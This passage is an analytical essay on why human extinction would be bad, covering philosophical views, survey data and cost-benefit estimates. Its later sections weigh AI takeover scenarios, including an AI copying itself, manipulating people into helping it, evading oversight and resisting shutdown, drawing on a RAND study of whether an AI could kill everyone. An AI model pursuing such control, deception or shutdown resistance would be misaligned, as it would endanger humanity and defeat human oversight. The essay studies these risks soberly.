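People who refuse to add up future happiness can still think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Schell's main reason is close to that of Parfit's second group. He borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world" of institutions, cities, art and science, which each person enters at birth and leaves behind at death. He also quotes Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn because its aims take many generations to achieve. Extinction would end that partnership and leave the work of the dead unfinished.

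One can also express this view as a duty to the past. Schell cites the Gettysburg Address, in which Abraham Lincoln said that the soldiers who died there had obliged the living to carry on their cause. The same could be said of those who died fighting Nazi Germany. McMahan adds that a person may be willing to die for a country only if they assume that others will live on. Even if every citizen would risk their own life, it doesn't follow that they would all accept a risk to everyone's lives.

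A duty to the dead is easy to dispute, since they will never know whether anyone kept it. Past generations also began conquests and persecutions that deserved to fail, so someone has to judge which of their projects to continue. McMahan offers two reasons that avoid these problems. The first is that living people rely on later generations to complete their work and preserve their culture, and much of what they do would lose its meaning if they knew that nobody would follow. People in Schell's sterile world would suffer this harm, but people killed in a sudden, unforeseen extinction would have no time to feel it. The second is that it may be good in itself for human culture to go on developing, whether or not this benefits people now alive.

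The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Mogensen groups him with G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, even when something equally good could replace them. Valuing humanity's survival doesn't commit anyone to wanting more people, just as someone can want a language to survive without wanting as many people as possible to speak it.

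On this view, the comparison between the 99% war and the war that killed everyone depends on whether humanity survives, regardless of whether the future would have held a trillion people or a few million. Humanity would survive the 99% war as long as the survivors had descendants, even if they never rebuilt cities or universities. But a defender of this view has to decide what counts as humanity. Mogensen imagines a distant future in which there are no human bodies, only billions of minds copied from human brains and running on computers. Someone who cares only about the sum of happiness could welcome that future, while someone who wants to conserve humanity might see it as a loss if those minds had become too unlike people today.

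Frick's claim also gives no figure for how much humanity's survival is worth. If most future lives were going to be miserable, it would be hard to insist that humanity should continue simply because it is valuable.

### A difference in kind or in size

On this view, extinction differs in kind from past catastrophes because it removes all future generations, which no number of Black Deaths would do if humanity survived each one. If extinction were only much larger, enough past catastrophes would add up to something equally bad.

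Sagan's calculation shows a difference in size. By his method, extinction today would equal about 18 million Black Deaths of 45 million deaths each. On Richardson's logarithmic scale, his estimate of 500 trillion lost lives has a magnitude of 14.7, six steps above a war that kills 500 million. Economists can also express such a loss in money. Rendall cites the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, "very conservatively". Sagan saw other losses too, including culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives, but did not measure them.

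Parfit's claim is also about size, because saying that one step is much greater than another requires comparing them. Lost achievements in art and science are a different sort of loss from lost happiness, but he uses both to support the same comparison.

McMahan offers a better test of whether the number of future lives fully explains why extinction is bad. He compares the choice between extinction and survival with the choice between staying only on Earth and also settling a second planet, which would roughly double the number of future people. Extinction and the decision not to settle the planet would deny life to about the same number of people, yet most of us think extinction would be far worse. McMahan concludes that the number of lives can't be the whole explanation, and he explains the rest by the value of a continuing culture and the harm to living people. A strict utilitarian could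 reply that most of us are wrong about the second planet. If that reply fails, McMahan's argument shows that part of what is bad about extinction is different in kind, but not that this part is too great to weigh against anything else.

Schell makes the strongest claim and has the most trouble supporting it. He points out that people judge things by their usefulness, justice, beauty or goodness, and that these standards all presuppose people who can use them, so none can measure the worth of humanity as a whole. He accepts that, for this reason, we can't say in any simple sense that the end of the world would be bad. Extinction does differ in this way from the Black Death, whose survivors could judge what they had lost. But if no standard applies to extinction, none can show that it is "immeasurably greater" than every other disaster.

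Frick's position comes closest to showing a difference in kind without assuming an infinite stake. In a passage about scientific knowledge, Schell makes a useful comparison with a book, which people can go on copying as long as one copy survives. Burning the last copy destroys the work, which burning all the others did not, even if the copies were identical. The comparison doesn't show how much the work was worth, and a government weighing a small risk of extinction against a likely famine would need to answer that question about humanity's survival.

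### How people judge Parfit's case

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. The researchers then showed each of 1,251 British participants one version of Parfit's three outcomes.

Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, and one that killed 100%. The researchers chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. They did not say what the catastrophe was, and they replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations of its own.

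Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between nobody dying and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second.

In addition to the plain version, there were four variants:

- **Zebras.** The catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
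- **Sterility.** It left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody.
- **Reminder.** The text asked participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction.
- **Utopia.** Humanity went on to a very long and much happier future, even after losing 80% of its people, unless everyone died.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the plain and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

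| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him. Fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants who read the plain version of the question agreed with him. The step from peace involves 99 times as many deaths as the step to extinction in his own example, but only four times as many in the experiment, so the experiment's version favoured his answer more.

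Schubert and colleagues offer two main explanations: people concentrate on the immediate deaths because they sympathise with the victims, and they forget about the long term. The zebra and sterility versions support the first explanation, because more people found extinction uniquely bad when no humans died. The sterility version, which is close to Schell's thought experiment, had a clear effect in Britain, but the increase in the United States was small enough to be due to chance.

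The reminder version only partly supports the explanation about the long term. After reading that extinction would leave humanity with no future, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still thought that the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. They could not simply have forgotten the future, so perhaps they doubted that it would be good or thought that living people matter more than future people.

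The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. It guaranteed recovery, made the future both long and happy, and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these could have influenced participants' answers, including the loss of culture, which has nothing to do with the sum of happiness.

Participants who did better on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view, but the result compares different people and does not show that anyone changed their mind by thinking harder. The very high shares in the existential-risk group are also hard to interpret. Parfit's view may have led these participants to the cause, but the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and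 related social media groups, where many had probably already met his argument.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 about extinction, including how much they wanted to do about it. The surveys did not repeat Parfit's comparison. About two-thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and between 6% and 9% in each survey said it would be good. Among the reasons offered to them, Americans gave the strongest support to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Two of these reasons are close to Schell's.

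When the researchers asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought extinction had a 5% chance of happening this century, and that the chance would need to be 30% for reducing the risk to deserve the highest priority. In China, the median answers were 15% and 40%.

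Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which they would put it first from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how they ranked it against other problems. In the other, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those without training.

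These answers are hard to reconcile with Sagan's multiplier. If extinction is a million times as bad as a war that kills 500 million people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad, in expectation, as the certainty of that war. Most participants said the odds would have to be hundreds of thousands of times higher before they would put extinction first. Some may have doubted that governments could do much about the risk, which would make spending on it a poor use of money however bad extinction would be. However, two-thirds of the people in the training experiment thought that society could meaningfully reduce the risk.

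## The view that people who are never born lose nothing

The person-affecting view counts only what is worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, someone who dies at 20 loses their plans and sixty years they would have enjoyed, but a couple who decide against a third child take nothing from anybody. Extinction is therefore bad only because of what it does to the living, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse. Sagan, by contrast, counted a person who is never born as a loss equal to a death.

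In the 1970s the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote what became the view's slogan. As Melinda Roberts quotes him, with a slight correction, we are "in favour of making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) set out, and then reject, an argument for this neutrality by another philosopher, Rivka Weinberg. She argues that people need to exist to have interests, but existence isn't itself one of those interests. Someone who is never conceived has no interests, so staying unconceived can't go against any.

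Roberts argues that merely possible people matter as much as anyone, but that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. Possible people must matter, because otherwise a couple would have no reason to avoid conceiving a child who would live in agony. On this view, the loss to a child hit by a car counts, while a child who is never conceived may miss out on something without that making the world worse. She argues that our parents never owed us existence, though they had to treat us well once they decided to have us.

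This view reverses Parfit's judgement that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Only deaths count as losses, so the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as large as the step from there to extinction. It no longer matters whether the survivors would have rebuilt or how long the Earth stays habitable. The last 1% of people would also be living among ruins, so each of them might lose less by dying than the people killed earlier did.

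### What extinction would still take from the living

Extinction in a war or an AI disaster would still cut short every life in progress, many of them painfully. Knowing that it was coming could also harm people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes this harm in *Death and the Afterlife* (2012), where "the afterlife" means other people's lives after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live to a normal old age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Their own lives would be no shorter, yet he expects that most people would lose heart.

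Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, finds this plausible. Few people would keep looking for a cure for cancer if they were unlikely to find one before the last patient died, and politics, art and philosophy might come to seem just as pointless. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, which she quotes, no more babies are born, and a character calls the pleasures of the mind and senses "pathetic and crumbling defences". Many people also want descendants of their own, which Scheffler calls a desire for a "personalized relationship with the future".

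The person-affecting view can count these harms because they happen to people who exist. But they come from expecting extinction, not from extinction itself, so someone who firmly believes that AI will kill everyone by 2030 may lose heart now even if the forecast is wrong. The harms also don't grow with the number of people who would have lived later, so they don't justify Sagan's multiplier.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a case that removes even this harm. In it, everyone alive can take a pill that makes their lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile, so they become the last generation. McMahan thinks that taking it would make things worse, and since nobody alive is worse off, he concludes that the explanation must lie with the people who would never exist. A defender of the person-affecting view has to say that taking the pill does no harm and, other things being equal,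 is an improvement. Roberts doubts that anyone can judge the case reliably, because it requires imagining people who aren't bothered about being the last of their kind. The doubt is fair, but the defender is still committed to a conclusion that many people would find hard to accept.

### When it would be wrong to cause extinction

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, and only because of how it would affect them. Someone can object that a principle would leave them in pain, but not that it would leave the universe with less happiness.

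She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent a great many people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or early death.
- It would cause them psychological harm, such as despair or the loss of their projects.

She accepts only the last two. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object, and the general value of their lives gives no individual a personal reason to object. She follows the philosopher G. E. Moore in thinking that civilisation matters only because it matters to people, and after extinction nobody would be left to miss it.

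How extinction comes about therefore decides whether it is wrong. Forced sterilisation would be wrong even if it were painless and secret, because it would disrespect the people sterilised. If an asteroid caused extinction, nobody would have acted wrongly, except perhaps people who could have deflected it. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, extinction would wrong no one, although she struggles to imagine such a case. By this test, causing extinction through AI would plainly be wrong, since it would result from human decisions in which most of the victims had no say. But each victim would have the same complaint if the AI had killed only half of humanity.

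Finneron-Burns asks what would be wrong, while Parfit asked which outcome would be worse. She allows that extinction might be bad in some impersonal way that her theory doesn't cover, so a reader could accept her whole argument and still agree with Parfit's ranking.

Beard and Kaczmarek object that she considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens, when people also have an interest in receiving benefits. They draw on a posthumous paper in which Parfit argued that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If we prevent a happy life, nobody is worse off, but we have failed to do something that would have been good for someone. On this wider person-affecting principle, the generations who would never be born do count.

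Finneron-Burns warned that if possible people could object to not existing, they could object to almost anything, because nearly every action prevents somebody from being conceived. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the claims of possible people needn't be as strong as those of people who already exist. Weaker claims wouldn't rule out almost every action, but without some account of how much weaker they are, we can't tell how bad extinction is.

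### Descendants who owe their existence to a disaster

Parfit was also one of the first to describe the best-known difficulty for person-affecting views, the non-identity problem. Who someone is depends partly on which egg and sperm they came from. If their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. Large events change which people meet and when they have children, and within a few generations this changes who exists.

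Suppose a government's choices leave people two centuries from now poor and hungry, but with lives still worth living. Different choices would have produced different people. The hungry people can't claim that the government made them worse off, because they would never have lived if it had chosen differently. If an outcome is worse only when it is worse for someone, the government has harmed none of them.

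The same reasoning applies to the Black Death. It killed so many parents and led to so many new marriages that hardly any European born a century later would have existed without it. On this view, the plague harmed almost no one except people who were alive at the time or would have been born anyway. The view also implies that if a war killed 99% of people and the survivors' descendants lived in misery for a thousand years, their misery wouldn't count against the war as long as their lives were worth living, which most people would find very hard to believe.

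Finneron-Burns answers that the people who made the choice didn't know which individuals would result from it, so they can't defend it by saying that those individuals owe their lives to it. Whoever ends up hungry can reasonably reject the principle that allowed it. Nobody will ever be able to make the equivalent complaint about extinction, so she can protect future people from poverty without giving possible people a right to exist. Her answer helps someone judge whether the government acted wrongly, but it doesn't help someone who says that an outcome is bad only if it is worse for a particular person, because it doesn't identify anyone for whom the outcome is worse.

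### Miserable lives and happy lives

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly, but not wrong to choose not to have a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. McMahan rejects it because he holds that existence can benefit people as well as harm them.

Finneron-Burns replies that pregnancy and childbirth are too great a burden to impose on a person who doesn't want a child. This is a good argument against a duty to have children, but it has little bearing on extinction, which could prevent millions of people from having children they want.

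Roberts answers more generally that a loss counts only if the person exists in the world where they incur it. The miserable child meets this condition and the happy child, who is never born, does not. A critic may feel that this only restates the asymmetry, but it does show that the two judgements are consistent. McMahan faces a difficulty too. He concedes that if the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe, and that if the reason to create them is strong, people ought to have children far more often than most would accept.

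The asymmetry can also seem to make extinction desirable. If humanity survives, some of the billions of people born will have lives so bad that they would have been better off never existing. The philosopher Nils Holtug points out that their misery would count against survival, while the happiness of everyone else would not count in favor of it. Roberts discusses a similar case from McMahan, in which we could settle a distant planet knowing that most of its people would be happy and a few wretched. She thinks settling it would be permissible because each possible settler has a high chance of a good life. She compares this to a parent accepting a risky treatment that will probably help their child. She still thinks it would be better to leave the planet empty.

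Mogensen gives a different reply, which depends on what "neutral" means. He adapts an argument by the philosopher John Broome, in which each number stands for how well someone's whole life goes:

| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B only adds a life worth living to A, so if such additions are neutral, B isn't worse than A. C is better than B because it has more total wellbeing and shares it equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though the first person has lost a point and the only other change is neutral. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up something bad. In the same way, a future with many happy lives and a few miserable ones need not be worse than extinction.

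Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. Suppose again that one person starts at 5, then rises to 6 while a second person is added at 1. An outcome with both at 5 would be better than this, but no better than the starting point, because it only adds a life. So the outcome with the first person at 6 can't be better than the starting point either, despite that person's gain. Mogensen concludes that neutrality could cancel out other reasons for wanting humanity to survive in the same way. If the extra point stands for the years a person gains when no catastrophe kills them, the argument could undermine even the claim that killing everyone would be worse than sparing them.

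Defenders can avoid this problem by letting the comparison of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are possible. If nobody could bring about the equal outcome, it is irrelevant, and the longer life counts as a plain gain. Roberts's version works this way, because it treats an added life as neutral only when no available alternative would be better for the person added. Mogensen objects that a similar proposal from Frick would rank the same outcome differently depending on whether it arose naturally or someone chose it. Defenders of the person-affecting view can still hold that killing everyone is terrible, but they need a more complicated theory than Narveson's slogan suggests.

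### The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophe

Governments might not need to settle whether people who are never born lose anything. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophic risks, even if future generations count for nothing. They think policies based on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important moral considerations today, would require too much of voters, because longtermism would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

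They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than Grey and Segerie's. For the next hundred years they take Toby Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

or about 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. After allowing for people who die of other causes first, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

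Some of these inputs are too high. Ord's 10% for AI and 3% for pandemics refer to existential catastrophes, and an AI could permanently take control of humanity without killing 5 billion people. A full-scale nuclear war might also kill fewer than that. But Ord's figures leave out disasters from which humanity would recover, such as a pandemic that killed 6 billion.

To compare lives with dollars, Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life, which officials estimate from what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and its range started at about $7 million.

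Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

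0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

Because the benefits arrive later than the costs, they discount them at 7% a year for ten years:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The programme's benefits exceed its costs by more than half, even when counting only Americans and using the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate. About 79% of the benefit, or $510 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2023, and that alone would justify the programme.

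The case depends on the 0.1 points, a judgement that Shulman and Thornley support by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in one out of a thousand. But the programme would still break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600. The case doesn't require AI to be dangerous, because the other two risks alone come to about 8% a century. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the AI research would be worth its share of the money.

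### Charles Jones's comparison with COVID-19

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. He writes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar effort could be worthwhile.

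The figures are rougher than they look. Jones gives 1.3 million American deaths, about 0.4% of 330 million people, and just over 7 million deaths worldwide, about 0.09% of humanity. Those people died despite the precautions, so the danger the precautions were meant to reduce was larger than these shares suggest. A country can also lose 4% of its output without having chosen to spend that much. Jones says there is little sense that the amount was optimal, and he told Stanford GSB (2026) that the lesson is only how easy it is to justify large spending to avoid deaths.

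If a 0.3% or 0.4% risk justified giving up 4% of a year's GDP, a 1% risk would justify giving up 10% to 13%, or a little more than 1% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones's larger figures come from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

How much of that to spend depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's central case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The average best spending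 was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

On Jones's figures, 8.1% of American GDP is about $2.3 trillion a year, more than fifty times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. Shulman and Thornley ask whether particular measures are worth their cost, while Jones calculates the ideal amount to spend from an assumed relationship between money and safety. Nobody knows whether trillions of dollars would make AI safer in the way his formula assumes. The argument for spending more than governments do now is much stronger than the argument for spending any particular share of GDP.

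Counting only present people can also favour taking risks. Jones found in earlier work that if AI would reduce deaths from other causes, people might reasonably accept a fairly large chance that it kills everyone. Someone who expects to die of cancer in ten years may want AI to arrive soon. A person who counts future generations has much more reason to wait, since those generations would lose far less from a delay of a few decades than from never existing.

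### Near-term reasons and their limits

Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, accepts that the far future matters but doubts that this will persuade enough people. He cites a study in which people discounted lives saved in 20 years at 25% a year, and lives saved in 100 years at 8% a year. At those rates, saving one person today counts as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years, or 2,200 in 100 years.

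Almost all the catastrophes Baum lists could happen soon, so people who care only about themselves and their families have reason to prevent them. Many precautions also have other benefits. Preparing for the worst pandemics improves public health generally, and work to control one dangerous technology can help to control others. Baum recommends building such measures into what people already do, much as a town can include protection against storm surges in its ordinary planning.

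He thinks most actions, covering most of the total risk, can be justified in this way. The exceptions are costly measures, such as building elaborate refuges for survivors or giving up a technology, which may make sense only if we count the far future. For AI, near-term interests may therefore justify safety research and careful testing more easily than a permanent ban.

If people who are never born lose nothing, extinction through AI would still be the largest catastrophe in history, because no other has killed everyone. But it could be measured on the same scale as the Black Death, which Fabiano estimates killed about 10% of humanity; extinction would kill 100%. In expected deaths, a 1% chance of extinction would be as bad as a 10% chance of a new plague that killed 10% of the world's people. A government that could prevent only one of them would have no reason to choose preventing extinction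 merely because nobody would be left afterwards.

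## Whether what limited past catastrophes would limit one caused by AI

Every recorded disaster stopped well short of killing everyone. If whatever limited those disasters would also limit one caused by AI, the historical record is a fair guide to the danger. If not, AI might kill everyone without first causing a long run of smaller catastrophes, which is roughly what Hubinger's forecast requires.

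### Why the plague left survivors

An infectious disease needs a steady supply of people to infect. In the standard model of epidemics, which dates from the 1920s, the course of an outbreak depends on *R*₀, the number of people one patient infects when nobody is yet immune. As people die or recover, each new patient meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. Once patients infect fewer than one other person on average, the outbreak shrinks, and some people never catch it at all. If everyone mixes freely, the share who escape, *s*, satisfies

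*s* = *e*^(−*R*₀ × (1 − *s*))

When *R*₀ is 2, about 20% of people escape infection. When it is 10, only about 1 in 22,000 do, but that would still be about 380,000 people today. Real populations don't mix freely, so more would probably escape.

The bacterium that caused the Black Death also lived in rodents and fleas, so it could survive without infecting people. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt cites the biologists Kilpatrick and Altizer, who found that a disease is more likely to wipe out a species if it can also live in another one. The Black Death still left most of humanity alive, so a shortage of human hosts can't fully explain what limited the deaths.

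The Black Death's toll was also limited because many patients recovered. Without treatment, bubonic plague, the most common form, kills roughly 30% to 60% of the people who catch it. Survivors probably had some resistance afterwards. English chroniclers noted that the outbreak of 1361 killed many children, which makes sense if many of the adults had already survived the disease.

Distance protected other people from the plague. It didn't reach Iceland until 1402, apparently because it had killed so many people in Norway that ships stopped sailing. The Americas and Australia had no contact with the infected regions, and the pollen evidence suggests that even parts of Europe lost few people.

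What limited the Black Death would also limit a disease that an AI used as a weapon. It would not limit the AI itself, because software can keep copying itself however many people have died, and surviving one attack would not make anyone immune to the next. Distance would also protect people less from an AI that was looking for survivors than from a bacterium that spread wherever rats and ships happened to carry it.

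### Why the war left survivors

The governments that fought the Second World War all wanted some people to survive it. Germany wanted land for German settlers, Japan wanted an empire with subjects to work in it, and the Allies wanted their enemies to surrender. When Germany and Japan surrendered, most of the killing stopped, and the United States sent food to both.

The Nazi government's aim in the genocide of the Jews had no such limit. It meant to kill every Jew it could reach, and nothing its victims could have offered would have satisfied it. The killing ended because Allied armies defeated Germany. If an AI set out to kill all of humanity, there would be no outside army to defeat it.

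The armies of the time also couldn't reach everyone. Germany was short of oil and never managed to invade Britain across about 33 kilometres of sea, and most of Latin America saw no fighting. In August 1945 the United States had only two atomic bombs ready and dropped both. Nine countries now have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, so limits on production may offer only temporary protection against AI too.

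Surrender works when the winner gains something by letting the loser live. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) argues that a future AI would have no need to get rid of humans because they are so useful to it. He may be right as long as people can do some things at least as cheaply as machines. But AI companies are trying to build machines that can do nearly everything people do, and if they succeed, that protection will disappear.

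### What AI has in common with plagues and armies

Steinhardt finds that most causes of past catastrophes fall into a few groups, including large natural events, self-replicating organisms, and coordinated groups of people. He reasons that a cause can have worldwide effects only if it starts at that scale or can reach it, for example by copying itself or coordinating. AI could do both. An AI system that could plan as well as a general staff and copy itself in minutes would have no close precedent, since bacteria can't plan and an army needs about twenty years to raise a new soldier.

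He also expects that, if researchers can solve the technical problems of training many systems together, AI systems will coordinate better than people, who evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150. This comparison understates how well people coordinate, because governments, markets and armies let millions of strangers work together. The Soviet Union, for example, mobilised more than 30 million soldiers during the Second World War. AI systems may still coordinate faster, but they would be competing with these institutions.

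AI also still depends on human survival, because people generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its data centres. If everyone died tomorrow, every AI system would stop soon afterwards, whereas the plague bacterium could live on in rats. An AI that understood this and aimed to keep running would have a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until it could replace them.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks robots could remove AI's dependence on people. In a CNN story that Scripps News republished, he said that robots able to build power plants, factories and more robots would be "a new mechanical life form", and that people would no longer be able to turn the AI off. No such robots exist. The same article notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling his Optimus robots, which are nowhere near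 building one another.

A delay of years or even decades wouldn't refute Soares. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people had permanently lost control, an AI wouldn't need to hurry. It could turn one part of the population against another, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have billions of years to finish. This removes the time pressure that defeated Germany, but only by assuming that the AI already has permanent control. It is harder to explain how an AI would gain lasting control over billions of people while it still needed them.

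Soares thinks an AI could kill people without hating them. If it wanted to run more computers and didn't care about people, he expects that it would "just transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". People do something similar to other species. When Steinhardt grouped endangered species by the main threat to them, he counted about 360 threatened by habitat destruction, 250 by invasive species and disease, and 130 by hunting and fishing. People usually destroy habitats because they want the land for something else.

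The Black Death and the Second World War killed people one by one or city by city, so anyone they didn't reach could go on living. If AI made the whole Earth uninhabitable, nobody would survive. But doing that would take an enormous amount of industry, which people would presumably notice and try to stop.

### Vermeer's attempt to find a way

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a project with an engineer and a mathematician on whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered (Vermeer 2025, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*). They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong, excluding any disaster that left survivors.

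Vermeer and his colleagues studied nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer concludes that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of them. There are too few to strike everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, so some people would probably survive the nuclear winter.

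The team worried more about disease. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million, and people who had isolated themselves would be the hardest to infect. The team still judged an engineered pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat.

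So the project did not confirm its hypothesis outright. Vermeer concludes that extinction through AI would be very hard to cause but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) is more reassuring, reporting that the researchers conceded that they could not rule out extinction but "thought they probably should". This account is hard to reconcile with what Vermeer wrote about disease.

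The column also stresses that all three threats require human action, and that anyone attempting them would face "significant constraints". The need for human action offers limited protection, because people can contribute to a threat without knowing it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, told CNN in the story Scripps News republished that a much smarter AI could trick someone into helping it.

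The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team thought AI could cause "considerable devastation" only if someone programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. Extinction would take more. According to Scribner, AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. To keep operating after human extinction, it would also have to run power stations and chip factories without people.

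Other specialists make similar points about physical obstacles. In the same CNN story, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that turning a design for an organism into a working one is difficult, since many steps have to go right and one mistake can ruin the result. If this were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He added that laws, police and controls on supplies already stop most people from making dangerous weapons, even when information about them is public.

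Heidy Khlaaf noted that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, got in only because someone carried it there on a USB drive. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay, cites the same worm as evidence of the danger from AI, because it sabotaged machinery while sending false readings to the operators. Stuxnet supports both points, because isolation from the internet was a real barrier but a person got the worm past it.

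Soares says he worries about an AI that could start with almost nothing and invent something better than existing weapons, not about one that has to take those weapons over. The Los Angeles Times column quotes Vermeer's view that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", which is close to Khlaaf's objection that nobody can disprove them. Even if Vermeer is right, his careful study can't rule out the threat Soares describes, because it covers only three threats that scientists already understand.

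### Small forces that conquered large societies

People who fear AI often point out that small groups have defeated much larger ones. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, whose author wrote it with extensive help from AI, collects many examples. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with a small expedition. Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and broke up the government that ruled millions of people. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand Norman and allied soldiers won a battle that gave them control of England.

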